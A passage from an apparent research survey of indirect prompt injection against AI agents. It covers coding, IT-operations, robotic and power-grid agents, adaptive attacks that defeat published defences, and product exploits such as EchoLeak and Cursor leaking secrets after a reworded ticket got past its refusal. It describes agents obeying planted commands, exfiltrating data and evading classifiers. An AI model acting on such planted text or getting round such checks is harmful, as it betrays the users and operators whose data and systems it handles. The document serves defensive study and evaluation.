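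Where the planted text appears matters, as does its wording. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents by putting the same malicious text, byte for byte, in three places: a file of debugging notes, a log from a running program, and the error message returned when the agent ran something. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's action. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 8.9% of trials when the text was in the file, 35.6% when it was in the log and 93.3% when it was in the error message. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%.

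The error message may have worked so well because an agent that has just hit an error is looking for instructions on how to fix it. Control rooms also rely on logs and alarms, and experiments on agents that manage IT systems and industrial plant test this kind of poisoned telemetry directly. The error-message result is a reason to distrust any single attack success rate. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo's environments on two attack surfaces to see whether comparisons between models hold on both.

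### Defences that work on the model

Developers have tried to make models resist planted text by training them to rank instructions, by marking untrusted text and by screening text with a classifier.

Developers train a model to rank instructions by source, with the operator's standing instructions first, the user's requests second and text returned by tools last. They use examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one, and reward the model for following the higher one. Because fixed examples become outdated, some developers automate the attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, a system that keeps generating new attacks so that the model learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. This training makes the model strongly inclined to follow the ranking, but the model must still work out where a passage came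 from, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style could mislead the models they tested about its source.

Marking untrusted text is meant to help the model recognize its source. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) introduced methods that put delimiters around untrusted text, insert a marker throughout it, or convert it into an encoded form. The model is told that anything in this form is data. The version in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) inserts a special token every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body.

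The two papers give different explanations for why marking helps. The 2024 paper proposed it as a way to make the text's origin more noticeable to the model. The Gemini paper found that marking worked mainly by breaking up the tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads, which made the model less likely to treat the planted words as a command. If that is right, an attacker who finds wording that the model still reads as a command after marking will succeed.

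A classifier is a separate model, usually small, that reads each piece of outside text and stops the run if the text looks like an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues tried one in 2024 and found that it flagged so much harmless material that the agent became much less useful. A filter that made the agent choose its tools before reading anything untrusted worked better, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. This filter is similar to the privilege separation designs, but simpler.

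Operators can also warn the model. Fu and colleagues found that a general security warning left the agent useful but did little to stop attacks. A list of forbidden operations stopped many attacks but also made the agent refuse much legitimate work.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most papers that propose a defence test it against a fixed collection of known attacks. This is a weak test, since those attacks worked on older models and the defence's designers have often trained on similar ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew about the defence and worked to get around it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

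Their attacks all follow the same loop, in which the attacker writes a batch of candidate texts, scores how close each one came to success, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version, the scores train an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In another, a model rewrites the most promising texts. A third uses the target model's internal calculations to choose words, which requires full access to the model and proved unreliable. In the last, more than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and then revise their text.

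Ten of the 12 defences concern prompt injection. The attack success rates below are the best automated results that Nasr and colleagues report.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
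| StruQ | Trains the model on example attacks | Every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a detector from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on a dummy request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

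AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate. The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, guard against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful help from the model. Attacks succeeded against them in 98% and 100% of cases, respectively.

One successful attack on sandwiching presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for the user's task, so repeating the user's request only gave the agent another reason to comply. The same framing raised attempt rates in Mellafe Zuvic's experiment. Attacks on the classifiers often read like routine office policy, with nothing to flag. MELON relies on a planted command producing the same tool call whatever the user asked for, and the attackers beat it with text that made the agent act differently when it was only summarising. Attacks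 on StruQ mostly imitated the operator's standing instructions, exploiting the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They assumed plenty of computing power and many queries, and against the classifiers the attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each try. Somebody filling in a public leak form would not see those scores. Human contestants collectively solved every challenge in a selected subset where automated search succeeded 69% of the time, but a challenge counted as solved if any one of hundreds of contestants solved it. Nasr and colleagues don't offer their rates as a forecast, and they warn against using them to rank the defences because the test conditions varied.

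But an attacker can often practise on his own copy of a popular model, then send the finished text to the utility. The text may work even if the utility runs a different model, as the emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment often did. The defence MELON failed three times out of four even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Probably all 12 defences had holes that a determined attacker could find, and their original scores were near zero because the tests were weak. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

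They also suggest that it might work better to train a model against attacks that keep improving alongside it. In image recognition, this was the only training that produced meaningful robustness, though only to the kinds of attack used. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red uses the same approach, so the newest models are a better test of it than the defences from 2024 and 2025.

### Developers' own scores

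In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator. The test and the training both use GPT-Red's automated attacks, so the score may be a better guide to attacks of that kind than to those written by outsiders. The score is also an average over single queries, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed after many tries. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions, about the earlier Sol figure, that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

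Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports results on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security quotes the passage in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 3.77% on another company's test, largely because the two tests count different things.

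The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that operate a web browser. But if those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true failure rate of about 2% would still produce no successful attacks around one time in fourteen. The article also notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

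Results also vary with the setting, even for one model. VentureBeat reported from Opus 4.6's system card that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. VentureBeat reported that the card for Opus 4.8 gives a rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. A harder test may well explain the increase from zero, because the attacker was Gray Swan's Shade, a tool that adapts to the model. Opus 4.8's figure on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.5%, compared with 7.03% against Shade.

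All these numbers come from the companies that sell the models, and the companies decide which comparisons to publish. Gray Swan is an outside tester, but it has ties to model developers. Its staff worked with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes on a paper about a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The involvement of rival companies and two governments should make it hard for any one of them to bias the results, but it does not replace an evaluation by people with no stake in the models.

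### A small chance, repeated

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The chance reaches one half at 69 attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate as Anthropic's result against an adaptive attacker, and describes it as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

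Real attempts are not independent, however, as the published figures show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an older model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these and the later scores with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
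|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after many attempts. The main reason is probably that test cases differ in difficulty. In a test with 100 scenarios and an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt, an attacker who gets 100 tries at each scenario will succeed in about 63 of them if every scenario has the same 1% rate. If the attack always works in one scenario and never works in the other 99, the average for a single attempt is still 1%, but the attacker succeeds in only one scenario, however many tries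 they get. Most models fall between these two cases. When attempts don't improve, differences between scenarios can only lower the average below the formula's prediction, because each extra attempt adds less in scenarios where the attacker has probably already succeeded.

An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts. If he sees how the agent responded, his tenth text will be better than his first, which is how Nasr and colleagues raised success rates from near zero to above 90%. Because his success rate per attempt rises over time, the formula may underestimate his overall chance of success. Resending the same text to a model that nearly always gives the same reply barely raises that chance.

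This gives the utility a reason to control the number of attempts. The public leak form accepts unlimited tickets, and the agent reads them all. The utility could limit submissions and, in line with David C's advice on failed tool calls, treat any ticket that makes the agent attempt a forbidden change as an alarm. Both measures would reduce how often an attacker can test the model, though neither would change its score.

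An attacker can also try many targets. If one text has a 1% chance of working against each of 1,000 agents, the expected number of successes is ten, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents at 1,000 utilities run the same model with similar instructions, they will tend to respond alike. A text that works at one utility may then work at most of the others on the same night, while one that fails will probably fail at nearly all of them.

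## Experiments on agents that run IT systems and industrial plant

The tests described so far mostly involve agents that handle email, bookings or code. Agents can also keep computer systems running, which the industry calls AIOps (AI for IT operations). These agents spend much of their time reading telemetry. When an alert goes off, perhaps because a website is returning too many errors, the agent queries the logs, the metrics and the traces, which record the path each request took through the system. It then works out the cause and either recommends a fix to an engineer or applies it.

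Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues point out in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025) that earlier research on these agents assumed that telemetry was trustworthy, and they show that an outsider can write text into it. USENIX Security published a revised version in 2026.

### A false diagnosis in the logs

The attacker in this study has only the access of an ordinary visitor to a public website. He doesn't know which model or agent the target uses, what the system logs, or whether an engineer approves the agent's fixes. The attack works only if at least one telemetry record contains something a visitor sent. Most systems meet this condition because software tends to log an error together with the input that caused it. For example, an engineer investigating failed logins wants to see the usernames that were entered.

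The attacker first uses ordinary scanning tools to find out what software the site runs, and picks a harmful "fix" that suits that software. An automated tool, AIOpsDoom, then maps the places where the site accepts input and sends them malformed requests containing the attacker's text. The site logs errors for these requests, and some of the log entries include the text. In one run against a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 such entries. The burst of errors can also set off the alert that starts the agent.

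The planted text contains a plausible but false cause for the errors and a remedy that would weaken the system. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking usually means that an AI system exploits a flaw in its goal or environment to get credit for little effort, but here the attacker plants the shortcut. The agent is still trying to clear the alert, so this is the false-fact route described earlier, with a recommended action added.

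In one example, the tool asked the social network to follow a user who didn't exist, and gave the false diagnosis as the user's name. The application logged that this "user" was not registered. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, checked several metrics, read the logs and concluded that an outdated web server was causing the errors. It recommended an upgrade from a package source that the attacker had named, which would let him install any software he chose. A genuine log entry about a missing user wouldn't normally contain repair advice, but the agent accepted it. It also added the server's exact version number, which the planted text hadn't mentioned. Pasquini and colleagues note that true details like this make a false diagnosis more convincing to the engineer who has to approve the fix.

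### How often the attack worked

Pasquini and colleagues tested two agents from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates IT incidents, running each on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The targets were a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. The attacker had one of three aims: to add a malicious package source, to downgrade a service to a version with known flaws, or to weaken a security setting. The team ran each combination five times, for a total of 180 trials. An attack counted as successful if the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. Another model judged whether they matched, and the team checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes.

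The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. Flash, an agent that supervises its own workflow and draws on past failures, still fell for the attack in 82.2% of trials with GPT-4.1. The attack succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. However, the paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 failed attacks on the hotel system, which would make that rate 78% and the overall rate 89%. The hotel system was harder to attack because the planted text could reach only its traces, which record web addresses. Converting the text into a web address garbled it, and the agent often ignored the result.

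The agent almost always accepted a false diagnosis, but it did not obey cruder commands. On the social network, the team replaced the false diagnosis with ten familiar prompt injections, such as commands to ignore all previous instructions, and kept everything else the same. None of the injections worked, and in about half the runs the agent recognised the log entries as an attack and proposed countermeasures.

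Detectors of planted instructions did badly too. The team tested Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel on every line the agent read. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted entry, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None of them raised a false alarm. They probably failed for the same reason as the classifiers in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, since a false diagnosis doesn't try to override the agent's instructions.

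Some features of the set-up probably raised the success rate. The applications had no real fault, so the agent had only the attacker's errors to explain and only the attacker's explanation for them. In a genuine outage, it would have to weigh the planted entry against evidence of the actual cause. A run also counted as a success if the agent arrived at the attacker's remedy, which an engineer might still reject. On the other hand, both agents could issue shell commands, so they could test the diagnosis before accepting it. The alert made little difference, as the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs when Flash with GPT-4.1 inspected the systems on a schedule instead.

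### Tests on newer models

The team used old models, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 and one of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the attack on models released in 2026. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o at noticing that a log entry made no sense, so current models may well do better still.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026), by an independent researcher, is the closest test on newer models. In April 2026, Shah had eight models debug problems in a cloud account and planted repair commands in 32 records, including server logs, error reports and build output. The more carefully written commands cited invented runbook numbers. Ten further records contained ordinary errors and no attack. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran. Each model saw each record five times, which gave 160 attack trials and 50 harmless trials per model.

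| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
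| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, and it recognised an injection in 72% of attack trials. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of the harmless ones, so the planted text probably still influenced it. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often after harmless records as after planted ones, which suggests that it was somewhat reckless even without an attack. The comparison is rough because the harmless records were few and differed in content, and Shah identified dangerous commands by simple pattern matching.

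Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a suspicious outside address in one planted command and removed it, but issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

Telling the models to investigate but not fix anything cut the rate at which they copied the command word for word to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still did so 30% of the time. This instruction also rules out automatic repair. Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, caught none of the 32 planted texts, and Microsoft's, Prompt Shield, caught one. Both detected the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log format.

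The low rates for the Claude models are evidence that newer models resist planted repair commands. They are weaker evidence that these models would resist a false diagnosis tailored to the errors the agent is investigating, and the usual scoring methods would miss some cases where such a diagnosis misleads the agent. *OpenSec* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to security incidents, counts a violation when a tool call contains something, such as a domain name, that appeared only in planted text. This catches an agent that copies the attacker's details, but not one that accepts a false diagnosis and acts on it without copying them.

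Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to transfer to security operations centres, where AI systems read logs to look for intruders. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests text planted in logs in that setting, but it uses one small OpenAI model, synthetic logs and no tools, so its results are a poor guide to agents that can act on what they read.

### Hiding what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which identifies the parts of the telemetry that a visitor can write in and always hides them from the agent, without judging whether the text looks malicious.

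Before deployment, the operator runs the same crawling and error-triggering tool against their own system, with a unique harmless marker in place of the attack text. They then search all the telemetry for the marker to find where a visitor could insert text. A language model writes a pattern that matches each such record and labels its parts, so that the software can tell a timestamp or an error code from a username supplied by an outsider. An attacker cannot influence the patterns because no visitor's text is present when they are written. Pasquini and colleagues still advise having a person check them, since an automatically written pattern may not match every possible input.

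When the agent later asks for telemetry, the software replaces each outside value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused forty errors, but not what that user typed. Human engineers can still read the original records. The set-up produced 84 patterns for the social network, 12 for the hotel system and 132 for the shop. When the team repeated its attacks with the shield in place, none succeeded.

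This works because an operations agent rarely needs to know what visitors typed. To check, the team gave the Flash agent 12 incident tasks with no attack, three times each. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 of 36 with it. But the tasks cover only two faults, an unregistered database user and a misconfigured network port, and neither depends on what a visitor sends. The agent also failed five of the 12 tasks in every run, with and without the shield, so those tasks could not show whether the shield makes the agent less successful.

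In other faults, the agent needs the hidden value to find the cause. If a program crashes on names that contain an unusual character, an agent that sees only "User#12" can tell who triggered the crash but not why. Pasquini and colleagues make a similar point about assistants that answer questions about web pages, which need the outside text itself. Similarly, a leak report to the water utility contains where the water is coming up and how fast, and an agent that saw only "Ticket#12" could not send anybody to the right street.

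The shield also depends on the set-up finding every entry point, and on records being regular enough for a pattern to match. A software update that adds a new kind of log message could open a gap. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes a format that isolates outside text, such as exception messages, from the start. That would remove much of the search for entry points, but an agent that needs the outside text would still have to read it. The shield also cannot stop an attacker who reaches the agent through something other than telemetry, such as a malicious tool.

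### Channels that carry text and channels that carry numbers

The shield covers text that arrives in a predictable place. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which concerns agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, lists log lines, annotations, labels and ticket bodies among the things an attacker might write. The water utility's equivalents are tickets, staff comments on alarms, and device names. A contractor who gets to name the sensor he installs may be able to fit an instruction in the name.

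If the software accepts a pressure reading only as a number within a certain range, whoever controls the sensor cannot use it to send the agent an instruction. Scanning the reading for planted commands would therefore be pointless, and hiding it would leave the agent unable to do its job. But the reading can be false, so an agent that takes only numbers from outside can still be misled, even though it is safe from planted instructions.

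The protection lasts only as long as the software enforces the format. If a reading arrives as text with a free-form device name or comment attached, the attacker can write words again. Some channels only partly restrict what an attacker can write. In the hotel system's traces, for example, the encoding garbled the planted text, but the attack still usually worked.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an agent connected to real industrial controllers acts on a false document, label or reading. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) connected agents to four commercial controllers running simulated processes, but the agents were the attackers, so the results don't show whether an obedient agent can be misled. The relevant experiments involve industrial paperwork, a simulated robot and a simulated power grid.

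### Industrial documents

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested models that turn industrial documents into other documents. The six tasks included classifying hazards from a supplier's safety sheet, extracting details from vendors' quotes, and writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The attacker's text appeared either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt. It was meant to make the model ignore its instructions, leave something out, change a fact, break the required format or leak information.

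Across five models and 3,000 trials, the attacks succeeded 65.1% of the time. The rate was 57.0% when the attack text was in the source document. That figure is more relevant to attacks by outsiders, because anyone who can add to the prompt itself already has access to the system. Success rates varied more by model than by task. They were above 80% for three small open models, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet.

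False facts were the most successful attack on every task, with success rates from 74% to 97%. The highest rate was for maintenance work orders, the task closest to what the utility's agent does. The other four kinds of attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet at rates of 0% to 5%, but it put the false fact into its output in 45% of trials. GPT-4o did so in every trial.

A high rate here may reflect the task, which gave the models a single source, more than the models' gullibility. A model that copies a supplier's data into a standard form is supposed to reproduce what the supplier wrote, and it has nothing to check a false figure against. According to Watson and colleagues, the attack presented a piece of information as wrong and in need of changing, and genuine documents contain corrections too. Watson and colleagues similarly conclude that such systems need several sources to check against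 each other.

The paper also calls the Claude model Sonnet 4.6 in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, and it mentions three versions of each attack, though the number of trials fits two. These inconsistencies can't explain the wide gap between false facts and the other attacks, but it is hard to tell which Claude model produced the exact rates reported.

A model can spot an attack and still mishandle it. In one procurement task, Claude Sonnet ignored an instruction to record an $11,040 quote as one cent and explained why. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but included the number in the warning. All the outputs were documents, so the study doesn't test whether a person or another agent would act on a false document.

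### A simulated robot

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested text and numeric channels on the same simulated wheeled robot, with a language model choosing its movements. The robot read labels through its camera and transcribed speech from its microphone. A harmless label sent it to zone A, and an attacker's version added words meant to send it to zone B. An attack counted as successful if the robot went to B.

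Each of five models was shown three versions of the label, 100 times per version. Llama 3.3 70B and the small Gemma 3n obeyed every version every time. Two other models always ignored a plain instruction to disregard the original destination, but always obeyed when the text imitated the formatting of a system message. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a passage by how it looks.

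To test the numeric channel, Dorzhiev sent the robot false readings from its lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to obstacles. Ordinary software turned the 360 distances into a short description of which directions were clear and put it in the model's standing instructions. The attacker controlled only the distances. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model in this test, turned or stopped as the attacker wanted in all 30 runs of each of three versions. In one version, the path ahead was clear but the readings showed obstacles in the other seven directions, and the robot stopped.

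The model's response was sensible in two of the versions, so the 100% rate is less alarming than it sounds. A robot should turn when it detects an obstacle 30 centimetres ahead and stop when there are obstacles on every side, as a conventional controller would. Dorzhiev concludes from the result that the model doesn't check a reading against other sensors or earlier readings. That is probably true, but the model received only one summary of one scan, so it had little to check the reading against. The model also ran at its lowest randomness setting, so 30 identical results provide little more evidence than one.

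The attacker also needed access to the messaging system that connects the robot's parts, which has no authentication by default. Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone with this access could drive the robot directly. He studied the false readings because they are harder to notice, as the logs show a robot properly avoiding obstacles. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) also lists these "ghost" obstacles among the threats to such robots.

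### A simulated power grid

The most careful test of false readings is *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), which simulates a local power grid with 26 solar installations. Voltage rises when the installations export a lot of power, and it must stay within 5% of its nominal value. The operator therefore caps exports, and an agent can propose raising a cap. A separate program, which Xia calls a gate, predicts the resulting voltage and rejects the request if that voltage would exceed the limit. The gate contains no language model, so it can't be persuaded to approve a request.

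But the gate works out the grid's current state from the same readings the agent uses. Xia gave an attacker control of the data solar installations report. The attacker made the voltage seem lower than it was, which led the gate to approve 95% of unsafe requests.

The gate's standard tests for bad data didn't prevent this. They find the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, then look for readings that fit it poorly. If somebody changes reading $i$ by an amount $\delta$, the mismatch for that reading changes by

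$$(1 - \ell_i)\,\delta$$

where $\ell_i$ measures how closely the estimate follows that reading. When no other measurement can confirm a reading, $\ell_i$ is close to 1, so the estimate moves to fit the lie and almost no mismatch remains. For the solar installations' reports of active power, the part that makes them useful, the median value of $1 - \ell_i$ was 0.010. Only about 1% of a false change would typically show up as a mismatch in that reading.

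Xia's remedy uses smart meters, which reach the operator through a channel that the attacker doesn't control. For each of a few points on the grid, the gate takes the measured voltage $y_j$, adds the rise $\Delta \hat{v}_j$ that it expects the request to cause, and checks that

$$y_j + \Delta \hat{v}_j \le V_{\max} + \tau$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the limit and $\tau$ a small tolerance. It checks the points where the request would raise the voltage most. If it chose the points with the highest estimated voltage instead, the attacker could falsify the estimate to keep the dangerous point off the list. If the records of the grid might be wrong as well, the gate can try part of the change first and compare the actual rise with the prediction.

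With the meters, the gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests. It also refused 22% of safe ones, all of them within 1% of the limit. Feeding the same meter readings into the ordinary estimate helped less. When both methods refused the same share of safe requests, the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests and the separate check approved 8%. Attackers who adapted to each gate got more unsafe requests approved. Xia had to change how the gate predicts the voltage rise to close one route the attackers found, and they still got 20% of unsafe requests past the separate check and 78% past the estimate. The requests were close to the limit by design, so a grossly unsafe one would presumably be harder to get approved.

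None of these percentages depends on a language model, because the gate evaluated each request regardless of who made it. A conventional controller that relied on the same telemetry would have the same weakness. In separate tests, Xia used Claude models as the agent. The models often checked the estimate against the smart meters without being told to, but an injected note or an error in the records of how equipment was connected led them to approve unsafe requests. The gate blocked nearly all of those requests. When the agents had the gate as a tool, they used it in 93% to 100% of episodes.

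The results depend on Xia's assumption that the attacker cannot alter the smart meters. The water utility's check against a flow meter depends on the same assumption, which fails if one contractor calibrates both instruments.

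## Researchers' demonstrations on products in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built the agent's workplace themselves. Other researchers have attacked commercial products, usually in their own test accounts. Their demonstrations show how an outsider's text reached a real product's privileges and which permission checks it passed on the way. They don't provide an attack success rate, because the researchers keep trying until an attack works and then publish the success.

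### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a company's documents to answer questions, which only employees can ask. Software retrieves material that seems relevant from the employee's mailbox, files and chats and gives it to the model with the question. The mailbox also holds messages from outsiders, and Aim Labs, a security research group, used one such message to extract data in an attack it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's account of the attack.

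The attacker sends an employee a long email with sections that look like guides to different personnel matters. Copilot then has a fair chance of retrieving one of these sections, whatever the employee later asks. Every section contains the same instruction to take the most sensitive item in the material the model has received and attach it to a web address. The wording addresses the human recipient and never mentions AI, which was enough to get the email past Microsoft's classifier for planted prompts.

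Copilot couldn't send email, so the instruction made the model include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's address. Browsers fetch images automatically, so the employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft had two safeguards. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative notation for links. The other let the browser load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own. Aim Labs found a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain that would fetch any address a caller supplied. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server, delivering the data in the request.

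Ravia compares the email to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected resources, which is the problem Hardy described. The attack used two deputies. Copilot used the employee's access to read documents for an attacker who had none, and the Teams service then made a request for the attacker from a domain the browser trusted. The Teams service is a conventional confused deputy with no language model involved, so Microsoft could repair it by conventional means.

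The attack could expose only what was in the model's context, such as the conversation so far and the documents retrieved for the question. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in their academic case study *EchoLeak* that the email could make Copilot access internal files, but Ravia's report supports only the narrower claim. The context could still include confidential material, since employees presumably ask Copilot about confidential matters quite often.

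Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May, and the public announcement followed on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

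Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft now strips the alternative link notation and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options work however the attacker words the email, but they make Copilot less useful to anyone whose job is answering outside messages.

### Support tickets

The water utility's public leak form has close counterparts in commercial software. Atlassian's Jira tracks requests and tasks, and many companies let outsiders file tickets in it through a web portal. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the security firm Cato Networks, demonstrates an attack through such a portal. An outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then asks an AI assistant, connected to Jira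 through Atlassian's own server, to process the ticket. The assistant looks up internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

Every call runs with the engineer's permissions. Willison's commentary on the demonstration, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, quotes Atlassian's promise that its server keeps data secure and within permissions. In a sense it did, since the engineer was entitled to read the data and edit the ticket. But nothing checked whether the ticket's author was entitled to see the data.

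The Cato post doesn't report how many attempts failed. It also describes a worse, hypothetical attack in which a partner's stolen email account leads to malware on an employee's computer. In its note to customers, Atlassian calls connecting AI clients to its products "a customer-elected action". It recommends giving the AI the least access it needs and having a person review every change, but announces no fix to the product. Customers choose what to connect, but Jira records who filed each ticket, so Atlassian is better placed than its customers to build a check on that information.

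In a second demonstration through Jira, the outsider sends an email instead of visiting a portal. Many companies automatically copy emails from a customer-support system into Jira. *AgentFlayer*, a series of posts by Zenity Labs, another security firm, describes a developer asking Cursor, an AI code editor, to handle a ticket that had arrived this way. When the ticket openly asked for the secret keys in the developer's code, Cursor refused on the grounds that it shouldn't expose sensitive data. When the ticket used an innocuous word for the keys instead, Cursor found a secret token and leaked it.

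The author then tried to get at dummy login credentials stored elsewhere on the developer's computer. Cursor rejected several attempts, but a disguised troubleshooting request got it to read them, even though a setting meant to protect outside files was on. Cursor was then ready to send the credentials out, but did not because the author had turned off the mode in which it acts without asking. The attack depends on developers leaving that mode on, which Zenity Labs calls common because approving every action is exhausting.

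Three days after the report, Cursor's staff replied that this was "a known issue". They advised users to connect only to trusted content and to list sensitive files for the editor to skip. Zenity Labs warns that such a list does not guarantee protection.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a similar attack by the firm General Analysis on a database assistant. Supabase provides app developers with databases that can apply row-level security, rules that determine which records each login may see. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* explains that the set-up had three logins. Customers could create their own support tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but could not open sensitive tables. The developer's assistant, again Cursor, used a service login exempt from row-level security.

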